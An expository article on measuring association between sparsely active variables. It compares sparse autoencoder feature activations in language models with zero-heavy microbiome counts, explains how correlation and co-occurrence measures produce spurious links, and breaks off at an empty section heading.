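# Measuring association between sparsely active features without spurious links

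## Sparse activations, microbial counts and four kinds of spurious link

A measure of association, such as correlation, is a number that describes how closely two variables go together. Researchers often compute one for every pair of variables in a table and draw the high-scoring pairs as edges in an association graph, a network whose nodes are the variables. This procedure is unreliable when most of the table is zeros. Two variables that are almost always zero will match in almost every row, whatever they represent, and the rows where either one is active may be too few to show whether the two are related. Some edges will then be spurious links, meaning that they do not reflect the relation the analyst set out to find.

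Two fields work with tables like this. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, record which learned features of a language model are active on which words. Microbial ecologists count each kind of microbe in samples of seawater, soil or gut contents. The ecologists have had more time to find out where the method fails. Wang and Tu (2022), in *Effective data filtering is prerequisite for robust microbial association network construction*, counted about 15 papers on microbial networks in the PubMed database for 2009 and about 581 for 2021. Most feature tables in interpretability research date from 2023 or later.

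### Features and the activation table

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) describe the usual working assumption in *The Geometry of Concepts*. Under this assumption, the network computes many features, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are active at once. The activation vector is then the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by that feature's strength.

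A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from examples. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, define it by two equations. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec}$$

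Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $f(x)$ non-negative and makes most of them exactly zero. JumpReLU zeroes values below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature, while TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

Running an SAE over a body of text gives the activation table, with one row per token and one column per feature. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features, aiming for 10 to 150 active features per token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 or 65,000 features for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 80 or 160 active. An SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 27B has about 134 active on an average token,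 so 99.9% of its table is zeros.

The average feature in that last dictionary is active on 0.1% of tokens, a share called its firing rate. Two such features, if independent, would both fire on one token in a million. Firing rates also vary widely within real dictionaries. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) deals with features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The firing rates in a dictionary sum to the average number of features active per token, so at most 1,340 of the 131,000 features could be that common, and each one that is lowers the average rate of the others. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations meant to resemble real ones, includes this long tail, with base firing probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%.

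A graph drawn from such a table can show how features relate, which the flat list from an SAE does not. Winnicki (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, argues for turning that list into a map of what the model knows. Two features that fire on the same tokens may be duplicates, and a feature that fires almost only when a broader one does may be its child. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this kind of co-occurrence to arrange features into families. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of features that jointly represent a concept such as "China" or "capital city".

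The graph can also describe the text, with the model used only to extract features from it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched 5,000 internet comments for unexpected pairs of features and found that features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

These studies do not all use the same rows. Deng and colleagues correlated features across the tokens of a single prompt. Li and colleagues counted two features as co-occurring if both fired in the same 256-token block, and Jiang and colleagues took each feature's highest activation over a whole document. A claim that two features "fire together" means little unless the window is stated. For example, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would appear in about 23% of 256-token blocks if its firings fell at random, and in fewer in practice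 because firings bunch together.

### The microbiome table

A microbiome is the community of microorganisms in one habitat or host. It contains hundreds to thousands of species (Lange, Kranert and colleagues, 2024, *Microbiome modeling*), many of which do not grow in the laboratory. Ecologists therefore extract DNA from a whole sample and sequence it, often only a marker gene that differs between microbes. Software groups similar sequences into taxa (kinds of microbe) and counts the sequences in each. The resulting table has one row per sample and one column per taxon.

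Wang and Tu worked with a typical one, from the TARA Oceans expedition. It covers 139 ocean communities and 35,650 taxa. After they had cut every sample down to the same 39,410 reads, more than 88% of the entries in each sample were zero, and only 2,260 taxa, or 6.3%, appeared in 60 samples or more. (The share of samples that contain a taxon is its prevalence, the counterpart of a firing rate.)

*A comprehensive overview of microbiome data in the light of machine learning* separates three origins of a zero in a microbial count table: the taxon may be truly absent, its DNA may have degraded or been copied badly before sequencing, or the sequencer may have read too few fragments to catch it. The table doesn't show which of these produced the zero. *Ensuring That Fundamentals of Quantitative Microbiology Are Reflected in Microbial Diversity Analyses* points out that merging samples adds more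 zeros, because a taxon that occurs in only some samples receives a zero in all the others. Statisticians call data zero-inflated when they contain more zeros than the distribution fitted to the other values would produce. *Methodological Considerations in Longitudinal Analyses of Microbiome Data* puts the usual share of zeros at 70 to 90%.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Activation table | Microbiome table |
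|---|---|---|
| Rows | tokens, often millions | samples, usually hundreds |
| Columns | about 16,000 to 1 million features | thousands to tens of thousands of taxa |
| Share of zeros | 99% or more | commonly 70 to 90% |
| Origin of a zero | value below the SAE's cut-off | absence, lost DNA or too few reads |
| Total of a row | free to vary | an accident of sequencing |
| Neighbouring rows | strongly dependent | depends on how the samples were taken |

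Both tables are sparse and have a long tail of rare columns, which is why the ecologists' experience is relevant to SAEs. However, the zeros in microbial counts are less repeatable. A second sequencing run of the same sample may well find a taxon that the first one missed. An SAE can also miss something, since a value just under the threshold becomes zero, but running the same text through the same model gives the same zero every time.

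The difference in row totals is more serious. Faust (2021), in *Open challenges for microbial network construction and analysis*, notes that the number of reads in a sample is unrelated to the density of cells, so ecologists usually work with shares, which must add up to one. This constraint, called closure, produces false correlations by itself. SAE activations have no fixed sum, although a TopK design fixes how many features are active on each token.

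The main advantage of the activation table is its length, but that length calls for some caution because tokens from the same passage may not be independent. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that such tokens share high-level features, such as meaning and intent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides experimental support for a similar idea. It found that the model's internal state stayed aligned with a feature's direction on tokens after the one that had activated it. Activations from earlier tokens also helped to reconstruct later states, and this benefit disappeared in a control with shuffled activations. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues formally that standard SAE training amounts to assuming that features are independent over time.

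So a thousand tokens from one football report are, as far as the topic goes, closer to one observation than to a thousand, and an analyst who counts them as a thousand will find significant links far too easily. Ecologists can have the same problem. Deutschmann, Lima-Mendez and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling environmental effects in microbial association networks*, analysed ten years of monthly samples from one bay, where each month presumably resembles the one before. But with only 120 samples, the number of independent observations can't be overstated as much as it can with a million tokens.

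### Four causes of a spurious link

The simplest cause of a spurious link is chance. A dictionary of 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs. If all the features fired independently at the average rate, a typical pair would fire together once in a million independent tokens, but about 88,000 pairs would do so eight times or more. Each of those pairs would look strongly associated if examined alone.

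A link can also be an artefact of the measure or of a constraint on the data. The simple matching coefficient, one of five measures of co-occurrence that Li and colleagues compared, is the share of rows on which two features are both active or both silent. Two features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and never on the same one, agree on 99.8% of them. Faust warns of the same problem with microbes, where two taxa with matching zeros in most samples will look strongly associated even if their true numbers vary at random below the level of detection. A bloom is the standard example of a link created by a constraint on the data. When one microbe multiplies, the shares of all the others fall, and *Experimental design and quantitative analysis of microbial community multiomics* describes the spurious negative correlations that follow.

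Indirect links connect two variables through a third. *Soil Microbial Networks Shift Across a High-Elevation Successional Gradient* reports five positive correlations among photosynthetic bacteria and algae in young soils. These organisms may occur together only because they all grow well in bright light. Jiang and colleagues found a similar link in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Features for question-and-answer formats occurred together with features for software, and the shared passages were discussions in the style of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site that is one of the Pile's main sources.

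The remaining cause is the dictionary, meaning how the SAE has divided up the model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or age. An SAE may cover such a concept with a row of narrow features, one for each stretch of the scale. These features tend not to fire together, so they are negatively associated because the SAE has divided a single concept. If a small group of features jointly covers the whole scale, they fire together and the association is positive. The model's representation could be identical in both cases. Feature splitting and absorption, in which narrow features break up a broad one or take over part of its activity, can distort a graph in a similar way. Ecologists have a milder version of the problem, because what counts as a node in their networks depends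 on how finely the software groups the sequences.

Distinguishing these causes matters because more data helps with only one of them. Additional independent rows reduce the number of links that arise by chance, but they don't remove links caused by a shared habitat, a fixed total or an oddly divided concept, and they make those links look more certain. In practice the causes also occur together. Deutschmann and colleagues simulated communities of 50 microbes with known interactions, and the typical network they inferred had 1,087 of 1,225 possible edges. Only 60 of the inferred edges were true interactions, and the rest came from chance or from the shared environment. A stricter threshold for association strength did not solve the problem, because the strengths of true and false edges did not differ significantly in distribution in roughly two thirds of the simulated datasets.

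### Three aims

Whether a link is spurious depends on what the analyst wants to know. The most modest aim is to describe co-activation, meaning which features are active on the same token or in the same stated window of text. The link between software and question-and-answer formats is sound for this purpose, because it is true of the Pile and someone auditing that dataset would want to know it.

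A more demanding aim is to find direct dependence, the association that remains between two variables once others are held fixed. The software link should shrink or vanish when the analyst compares only passages from the same source. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* describes methods for finding direct dependence, which draw an edge between two taxa only if the other taxa in the network cannot account for their association. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* reports that a method of this family, applied to SAE features, produced graphs that raw correlations between activations did not explain well. The two aims can thus produce quite different graphs of the same dictionary, and both can be valid because they answer different questions. For example, a link between two algae that both grow well in light is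 useful to an ecologist who maps habitats, but spurious for one who is looking for microbes that feed each other.

Causal influence, unlike association, concerns what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Two features of the same SAE on the same token cannot influence each other inside the model, because the encoder computes both at once from the same activation vector. An edge between them can at best indicate a common origin. Deng and colleagues instead linked features in neighbouring layers, then set whole groups of linked features to zero and measured the effect on the model's predictions. In a typical prompt only two or three groups had a marked effect on the output, although every edge in every group had passed the same strict correlation threshold of 0.9. In one case, silencing the "China" group and amplifying the "Nigeria" group changed the answer to a question about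 China's capital from Beijing to Abuja. These results are good evidence that the groups influence the output, but not that any one feature in a group drives another, because the experiment did not test single edges.

Microbes or features can also influence each other without a visible link. Faust points out that microbes may interact too weakly to affect the make-up of the community. Similarly, a feature that suppresses another would leave very little trace in an activation table. Two independent features of average rarity have more than a one-in-three chance of never being active on the same token in a million tokens, so the lack of overlap is very weak evidence of suppression.

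## What Pearson and rank correlation do when most values are zero

Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and rescaling a variable does not change it. On sparse features, it mixes how often the features fire together with how strongly they fire when they do, which an analyst would usually want to keep separate.

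### Firing and magnitude in Pearson's r

To separate the two, we can write the activation of feature A as $X_A = B_A M_A$, where $B_A$ is 1 on tokens where A is active and 0 elsewhere, and $M_A$ is the magnitude. Let $p_A$ be the firing rate of A, $m_A$ its average magnitude when active, and $p_{AB}$ the share of tokens where both A and B are active.

The average of $X_A$ over all tokens is $p_A m_A$. The product $X_A X_B$ is zero except on shared tokens, so its average is $p_{AB}\,E_{AB}[M_A M_B]$, where $E_{AB}$ stands for the average over shared tokens only. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Adding and subtracting $p_{AB}\,m_A m_B$ splits it into two parts:

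$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_A,X_B) = \underbrace{m_A m_B\,(p_{AB} - p_A p_B)}_{\text{joint firing}} + \underbrace{p_{AB}\,\big(E_{AB}[M_A M_B] - m_A m_B\big)}_{\text{magnitudes}}$$

The firing term compares how often the two features fire together with how often they would if they were independent. The magnitude term is positive if the features are stronger than usual on the tokens where both fire, or if their strengths rise and fall together on those tokens.

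The variance of each feature is $p_A m_A^2\,(1 + c_A^2 - p_A)$, where $c_A$ is the standard deviation of the magnitude divided by its mean. If every activation of a feature had the same magnitude, $c_A$ and the magnitude term would both be zero, and $r$ would reduce to

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}},$$

the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's $r$ for on/off data.

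Variation in a feature's strength weakens its correlation with another feature, even when that variation is unrelated to the other feature. For rare features whose strengths are unrelated, $r$ is about $\varphi / \sqrt{(1+c_A^2)(1+c_B^2)}$. If two features always fire together, so that $\varphi = 1$, and their strengths follow independent exponential distributions, for which $c = 1$, their correlation is only about 0.5. The threshold of 0.9 that Deng and colleagues used would exclude this pair.

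### Features that never fire together

Activations are never negative, so the lowest possible covariance is the one for features that share no tokens, $-p_A p_B\,m_A m_B$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{p_A\,p_B}{(1+c_A^2-p_A)(1+c_B^2-p_B)}} \;\geq\; -\sqrt{\frac{p_A\,p_B}{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}}.$$

*Rarity of microbial species* (Cougoul, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) proved this bound for microbe counts. The bound depends only on how common the two variables are, and it applies when $p_A + p_B$ is below 1, because features more common than that must sometimes be active together. Two features of constant magnitude reach the bound exactly, while varying magnitudes keep $r$ even closer to zero.

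The table shows how little room this leaves. Two of its firing rates come from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which compared SAEs trained from different random starting points: 0.18%, the average for features that failed to reappear in another SAE, and 0.44%, the average for features that did reappear.

| Firing rate of both features | Lowest possible r | Joint firings expected in a million tokens | Chance of none if independent |
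|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.0010 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.18% | −0.0018 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 0.44% | −0.0044 | 19 | about 4 in a billion |
| 1% | −0.0101 | 100 | less than $10^{-43}$ |

At a firing rate of 0.1%, complete exclusion and independence are practically the same thing, both in the value of $r$ and in the evidence. At 1% they part ways. The correlation is still only −0.01, which most analysts would dismiss, but independent features would have fired together about 100 times and these never did. (The chances in the table assume independent tokens, which real text does not supply, so the evidence is weaker in practice, though hardly weak enough to rescue independence in the last row.)

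A graph that keeps only edges above some absolute value of $r$ will therefore contain almost no negative edges, even between features that are never active together. Wang and Tu used a threshold of 0.6 for their microbial networks. For two equally common features to reach −0.6, each would have to be active on at least 37.5% of tokens. The dictionary for Gemma 2 27B can contain at most 357 features that common.

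### One large value on a shared token

On the positive side there is no such ceiling, and a single token can be enough to create a strong correlation. Suppose that two independent features each fire on 1,000 tokens in a million, always at magnitude 1, except for one shared token where both reach 100. Independence predicts one joint firing and there is exactly one, so the firing term is zero. But the products $X_A X_B$ add up to $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$, and the squares of each feature add up to $999 + 10{,}000 = 10{,}999$. The averages are small enough to ignore here, which leaves

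$$r \approx \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}999} \approx 0.91.$$

The correlation of 0.91 comes entirely from the magnitude term. If the analyst deletes that one token and recomputes $r$, it falls to −0.001, the lowest value these features can have. The standard significance test wouldn't reveal the problem. It assumes roughly normal variables, so 0.91 on a million rows would count as overwhelming evidence.

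The less often the features fire, the smaller an outlier needs to be to inflate $r$. If the shared value is $h$ and all the others are 1, $r$ is roughly $h^2$ divided by $h^2$ plus the number of other firings. With 1,000 firings, a shared value of 10 gives only 0.09, while 32 gives about 0.5. With 100 firings, a value of 10 is enough to give 0.5. Replacing each activation $x$ by $\log(1+x)$ reduces this effect considerably, and in the original example it lowers $r$ from 0.91 to 0.04.

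Language models do produce a small number of extreme values, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some models these values put up to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction. Sparse autoencoders from different training runs reconstruct that direction with different sets of features. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

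Delisle and Tan did not measure correlations between features. But features that jointly rebuild one enormous component must be large on the same tokens, as in the example above. An analyst would presumably find strong links among them, and different ones after retraining the SAE. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of the top 50 features shared by two runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This would be a sensible step before computing any correlations.

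### Why dropping the joint zeros does not help

In most rows of an activation table both features are zero, and these rows affect the correlation. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* gives the example of two microbes that appear together at 100 sites, while 45 sites contain only the first and 65 only the second. If 10 more sites contain neither microbe, $r$ is −0.19, and if 200 do, it is 0.43. *Universal gut microbial relationships in the gut microbiome of wild baboons* reports an upward bias in real data, even though only 29.7% of the entries in its most detailed table were zero. Its explanation matches Faust's warning about variation hidden below the limit of detection.

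Discarding every row in which both values are zero, the obvious remedy, can make unrelated features look almost perfectly exclusive. The two independent features in the earlier example each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens and share one token. Discarding the joint zeros leaves 1,999 rows: 999 with A alone, 999 with B alone and one with both. In this smaller table, $\varphi = -0.999$.

The reason is that the remaining rows all satisfy the condition "A or B is active". If A is silent in one of them, B has to be active. Statisticians know this effect as Berkson's paradox. For on/off data, the coefficient after the removal is always

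$$\varphi = -\sqrt{P(B\text{ silent}\mid A\text{ active})\;P(A\text{ silent}\mid B\text{ active})},$$

which can never be positive. Two features that share 500 of their 1,000 firings are strongly associated, with $\varphi$ about 0.5 in the full table, but after the removal they score −0.5.

Wang and Tu nevertheless recommend excluding joint zeros, at least for abundant taxa. They compared six treatments of the zeros in the TARA Oceans table, including keeping all zeros, replacing them with 0.01, estimating them from similar samples, and discarding the samples in which both taxa were absent. The treatments produced very different networks. But the true network is unknown in a real survey, so Wang and Tu took the correlations without joint zeros as their standard and judged the other treatments by their distance from it.

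Berkson's paradox suggests a different reading of some of Wang and Tu's results. Replacing zeros with 0.01 gave correlations much higher than the standard, which they count against the practice. But this replacement doesn't change rank correlations on whole-number counts, because 0.01 is still below every positive count and the order stays the same. The gap must come from the joint zeros that the standard leaves out, and it is at least as plausible that the standard is too low. The problem is smaller for common taxa, but it remains. Two independent taxa that each occur in 60 of the 139 samples, the lower limit for Wang and Tu's set of common taxa, would have a $\varphi$ of −0.57 once joint zeros are removed, just short of their cut-off for a negative edge.

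Joint zeros show how rare the features are and hence how much overlap to expect. The difficulty is deciding which rows to include. For example, a corpus of a million tokens might include 10,000 tokens of legal text, and two features might each fire on 10% of the legal tokens, independently, and nowhere else. Their correlation is zero within the legal text but 0.10 over the whole corpus, because both features depend on the subject. To remove this indirect link, an analyst can restrict the analysis to legal text. This is safe because it selects rows by the document's subject, whereas dropping joint zeros selects them by the values of the two features being compared.

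The baboon study filtered out pairs of taxa that were often absent together, rather than filtering out samples. This loses some pairs, but it doesn't distort the correlations of those that remain.

### Ranks when nearly all values are tied

Rank correlations are the usual defence against outliers. Spearman's coefficient, $\rho$, is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, and tied values normally share their average rank. In the outlier example, the 999,000 zeros of each feature share a rank of about 499,500, while the active tokens have ranks between 999,001 and 1,000,000. The value of 100 therefore ranks barely above the values of 1, and $\rho$ is zero to five decimal places.

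Ranking provides this protection but discards nearly all the information about magnitude. For a feature with firing rate $p$ and no ties among its active values, the order of those values accounts for a share $p^3/(1-(1-p)^3)$ of the variance of the ranks. The share is one seventh at a rate of 50%, and less than a millionth at 0.1%. For rare features, Spearman's coefficient is therefore nearly equal to $\varphi$, and the lower bound from Cougoul and colleagues applies to it too.

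The correlation also changes in large jumps when most values are zero. In *Using null models to infer microbial co-occurrence networks*, Connor, Barberán and Clauset (2017) studied a table of 151 soil samples and 1,577 taxa with 85% zeros, and argued that ties at zero inflate Spearman correlations. The average for independent taxa stays near zero, but a single shared sample can produce a high correlation. Two taxa that each occur in two of the 151 samples reach about 0.49 if they share one, which happens by chance in about 2.6% of cases. Among more than a million pairs, such chance overlaps produce many spurious edges.

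Connor and colleagues broke the ties at random by adding a little noise to every count. At a correlation threshold of 0.36, the largest connected part of the network then shrank from 86% of the taxa to 18%. Many of the lost links were surely spurious, but giving the zeros random ranks also lowers the correlation between taxa that really are associated. Two taxa that occur in exactly the same 15% of samples, in the same order of abundance, have a rank correlation of only 0.39 when averaged over random tie-breaks. Taxa in fewer than about 14% of samples would on average fall below the threshold even if they were perfectly associated, so the procedure probably removed some real links between rare taxa.

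Statisticians have since found ways to handle the zeros without noise. These methods build on Kendall's coefficient, $\tau$, which compares tokens two at a time. A pair of tokens is concordant if both features are stronger on the same token, and discordant if A is stronger on one and B on the other. Kendall's $\tau$ is the probability of a concordant pair minus that of a discordant pair. If a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, it is zero on both tokens in 99.8% of pairs, and these ties count as neither.

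Perrone, van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data*, build on an earlier formula by Pimentel and colleagues that separates the zeros from the positive values. In the notation used here it reads

$$\tau = 2(p_{AB} - p_A p_B) + p_{AB}^2\,\tau_{AB} + 2p_{AB}\big[p_{A0}(1-2u_A) + p_{0B}(1-2u_B)\big].$$

Here $\tau_{AB}$ is Kendall's coefficient among the tokens where both features are active, and $p_{A0}$ and $p_{0B}$ are the shares of tokens where only A or only B is active. $u_A$ is the probability that A is stronger on a token where only A is active than on one where both are, and $u_B$ is the corresponding probability for B. The first term depends only on whether the features are active, as in the formula for Pearson's $r$, and the rest depends on magnitudes.

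Pimentel's formula assumes that no two positive values are equal, which suits SAE activations. Counts often tie at 1 or 2, so Perrone and colleagues added a correction for positive ties. They tested it on simulated pairs of counts with 150 observations. When extra zeros made up 20% of the probability and the true $\tau$ was 0.15, Pimentel's estimator averaged 0.24 and the corrected one averaged 0.15. With 80% extra zeros, the two performed about equally well, so the correction hardly matters for very sparse data. They also report that the ordinary tie-corrected version of Kendall's coefficient did poorly throughout. That comparison is a little unfair, because this version divides by the number of untied pairs, so it estimates a rescaled quantity.

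For Spearman's coefficient, Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, corrected an earlier formula that had overlooked some of the zeros in the comparison, and with it the published bounds. They define $\rho$ by concordance, without the usual adjustment for ties. For continuous magnitudes and features whose firing rates add up to less than 1, the attainable ranges are

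$$-3p_A p_B \le \rho \le 1 - (1-p_{min})^3, \qquad -2p_A p_B \le \tau \le 1 - (1-p_{min})^2,$$

where $p_{min}$ is the lower of the two firing rates. At a rate of 0.1% for both features, $\rho$ can only lie between −0.000003 and 0.003, and $\tau$ between −0.000002 and 0.002. Even a feature compared with itself has a $\tau$ of only 0.002. The manual for an R package that computes Pimentel's coefficient, CRAN's *Monotonic Association on Zero-Inflated Data*, warns users that the diagonal of the resulting matrix need not be 1.

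These bounds help in interpreting small correlations. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, simulated strongly associated counts with 80% extra zeros and obtained an average $\rho$ of 0.35, which is close to the maximum of 0.40 even though it would look moderate on the usual scale. They also examined 40,284 Spanish insurance customers, of whom 94% had made no motor claim and 91% no home claim. The correlation between the two kinds of claim was 0.0031, in an attainable range from −0.016 to 0.17. This association is weak both on the usual scale and relative to the attainable maximum, of which it is about 2%.

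Dividing every coefficient by its bound would make the scale run from −1 to 1 again, but this is risky for negative values. Among independent pairs of features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, 37% share no token in a million by chance, and each of those pairs would receive a −1. The new estimators and bounds show how large a value is relative to what was possible, but they do not make up for the missing observations.

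### How many negative links can be tested

Cougoul and colleagues asked how often those observations are missing in microbial surveys. They call a negative association untestable if even complete exclusion would fall within the range expected from independent taxa at the usual 5% level. For presence data, the test statistic is the number of samples times $\varphi^2$, and it must exceed 3.84. For two rare taxa that never occur together, this statistic nearly equals the number of samples they would be expected to share by chance, so exclusion is detectable only if that number is about four or more.

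To meet this condition, two equally common taxa must each occur in about 22% of samples when there are 50 samples, and in about 10% when there are 300. For a million independent tokens, the required firing rate is just under 0.2%, slightly above the average that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured for unstable features.

The proportion of testable pairs therefore depends on how many taxa are rare. When Cougoul and colleagues spread prevalence evenly between 0 and 1, more than 80% of pairs were testable in both directions with 300 samples. Real communities are far more skewed toward rare taxa, so they modelled them with a power law, in which the number of taxa falls off with prevalence $P$ as $P^k$, with $k$ between −1 and −2. For presence data, a negative association could never be significant in more than 50% of pairs at $k = -1$ and more than 90% at $k = -2$. For abundance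 data with 100 samples, the figures were 60% and 95%.

Collecting more samples increased the share, because a larger survey also picks up more rare taxa. This should not apply directly to SAEs, since the list of features is fixed and more text gives each feature more chances to fire. But a larger dictionary may have the same effect if it adds mostly rare features.

Cougoul and colleagues then checked whether a different measure would do better. They simulated pairs of taxa in 50 samples, with prevalence from 5% to 95% and an underlying correlation of −1, 0 or +1, and took the median of 100 runs for each setting. The five measures were:

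- Pearson's $r$, which did a poor job of detecting negative associations.
- Spearman's $\rho$, which did detect them, although its value depended heavily on prevalence.
- Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, an ecological measure of how much two lists of abundances differ. It gave the same values for negatively associated taxa as for unrelated ones.
- Mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about the other, which failed on negative associations in the same way.
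- The maximal information coefficient, a relative of mutual information designed to find relationships of any shape. It responded well, especially when the taxa were common.

All five were better at detecting positive associations than negative ones, though low prevalence interfered with both. Negative associations became harder to detect as the sum of the two prevalences fell, while positive ones became harder to detect as soon as either taxon became rare, because a rare taxon cannot overlap much with a common one.

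Cougoul and colleagues found the same limits in three popular network programs, CoNet, SPIEC-EASI and SparCC, which they tested on simulated tables of 50 samples and 100 taxa with 50 positive and 50 negative associations. All three had trouble once prevalence fell to about 20%, close to the point where negative associations become untestable. Positive associations were easier to recover, but low prevalence made them harder to detect too.

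They also found that abundances add little to presence data when taxa are rare. Across pairs of taxa in a honeybee survey, $r$ and $\varphi$ had a correlation of 0.78, and in simulations they agreed more as prevalence fell. The decomposition of $r$ suggests this happens because rare taxa share few samples, so few samples contribute to the magnitude term. However, the simulated counts followed a Poisson distribution apart from the extra zeros, which keeps large counts close to their mean, and the honeybee counts were log-transformed. An outlier like the shared token above, where $\varphi$ is 0 and $r$ is 0.91, was therefore unlikely in either dataset. The finding is a good reason to start with on/off data, but it doesn't guarantee that raw magnitudes are harmless.

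Cougoul and colleagues propose removing untestable pairs before building a network, which requires only the prevalence of each taxon. In their simulations with 300 taxa and 300 samples, about 70% of the pairs were untestable. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a true link ranks above a false one. The AUC was below 0.8 without filtering and above 0.9 with it, and removing the rarest taxa instead gave lower scores. The comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the scores cover only the pairs the filter kept, and it is designed to remove the hard ones. Filtering also cut CoNet's running time from 2,041 seconds to 667.

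A filter like this takes little compute, which makes it attractive for SAE features, where there are billions of pairs to consider. But the version in the study keeps only pairs that can be tested for both positive and negative association. Two features that each fire 1,000 times in a million tokens would fail, because independence predicts only one joint firing, too few for a negative association to be detectable. The filter would discard them even if they fired together 500 times. It would make more sense to test such pairs for positive association only and record the negative direction as unknown.

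## Measures built on joint firing: phi, Jaccard, odds ratio and mutual information

If magnitudes add little for rare variables, as Cougoul and colleagues found with microbes, an analyst can set them aside and record only whether each feature fires. Four counts then describe any pair of features. For two features that each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens, 100 of them shared, the counts are:

| | B active | B silent | Total |
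|---|---|---|---|
| A active | a = 100 | b = 900 | 1,000 |
| A silent | c = 900 | d = 998,100 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | N = 1,000,000 |

If these features were independent, we would expect them to share one token, so they fire together 100 times as often as they would by chance. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 80 indices condense such a table into one number. The table below gives eight common ones for this pair and for a second pair, whose features each fire only three times in a million tokens, including once together.

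| Measure | Formula | 1,000 firings each, 100 shared | 3 firings each, 1 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | $\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$ | 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard | $\frac{a}{a+b+c}$ | 0.053 | 0.20 |
| Dice | $\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$ | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Overlap coefficient | $\frac{a}{\min(a+b,\;a+c)}$ | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Odds ratio | $\frac{ad}{bc}$ | 123 | 250,000 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\log_2\frac{aN}{(a+b)(a+c)}$ | 6.6 bits | 16.8 bits |
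| Normalised PMI (NPMI) | $\mathrm{PMI}\,/\,\log_2(N/a)$ | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Mutual information | average of the PMI formula over all four cells | 0.0005 bits | 0.00002 bits |

Jaccard is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Dice rescales Jaccard and always ranks pairs in the same order. The overlap coefficient is the share of the rarer feature's firings on which the other feature also fires. The odds ratio divides the odds that B fires when A is active (100 to 900) by the odds when A is silent (900 to 998,100). PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected overlap, so each extra bit doubles that ratio. NPMI rescales PMI to run from −1 for features that never fire together, through 0 for independent ones, to 1 for features that only fire together.

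Seven of the eight measures rank the second pair above the first because of a single token on which both its features fire. If either feature had not fired there, phi would be almost zero and PMI would be minus infinity. In their search for unexpected links, Jiang and colleagues kept pairs of features with an NPMI above 0.6. They worked with whole documents, but the same cut-off would accept the second pair here and reject the first.

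A single coincidence can be informative. In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore considered words that occur only once in 500,000 pairs of English sentences and their French translations. The chance that an English and a French word of this kind land in the same sentence pair by accident is 1 in 500,000, so roughly 782 of the 391 million or so possible combinations should do so. The actual number was 19,312, which means that about 96% of these coincidences were real. But they all get the same score, so the score can't be used to identify the 4% that were accidental.

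The usual precaution is to require a minimum count. In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), Church and Hanks proposed PMI for finding words that go together, and excluded pairs seen five times or fewer because the measure was unstable for them. Their list of things one can drink includes rarer pairs and illustrates the problem. Martinis rank first with 12.6 bits from three occurrences, while water gets 7.2 bits from 43.

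### Whether joint absences count

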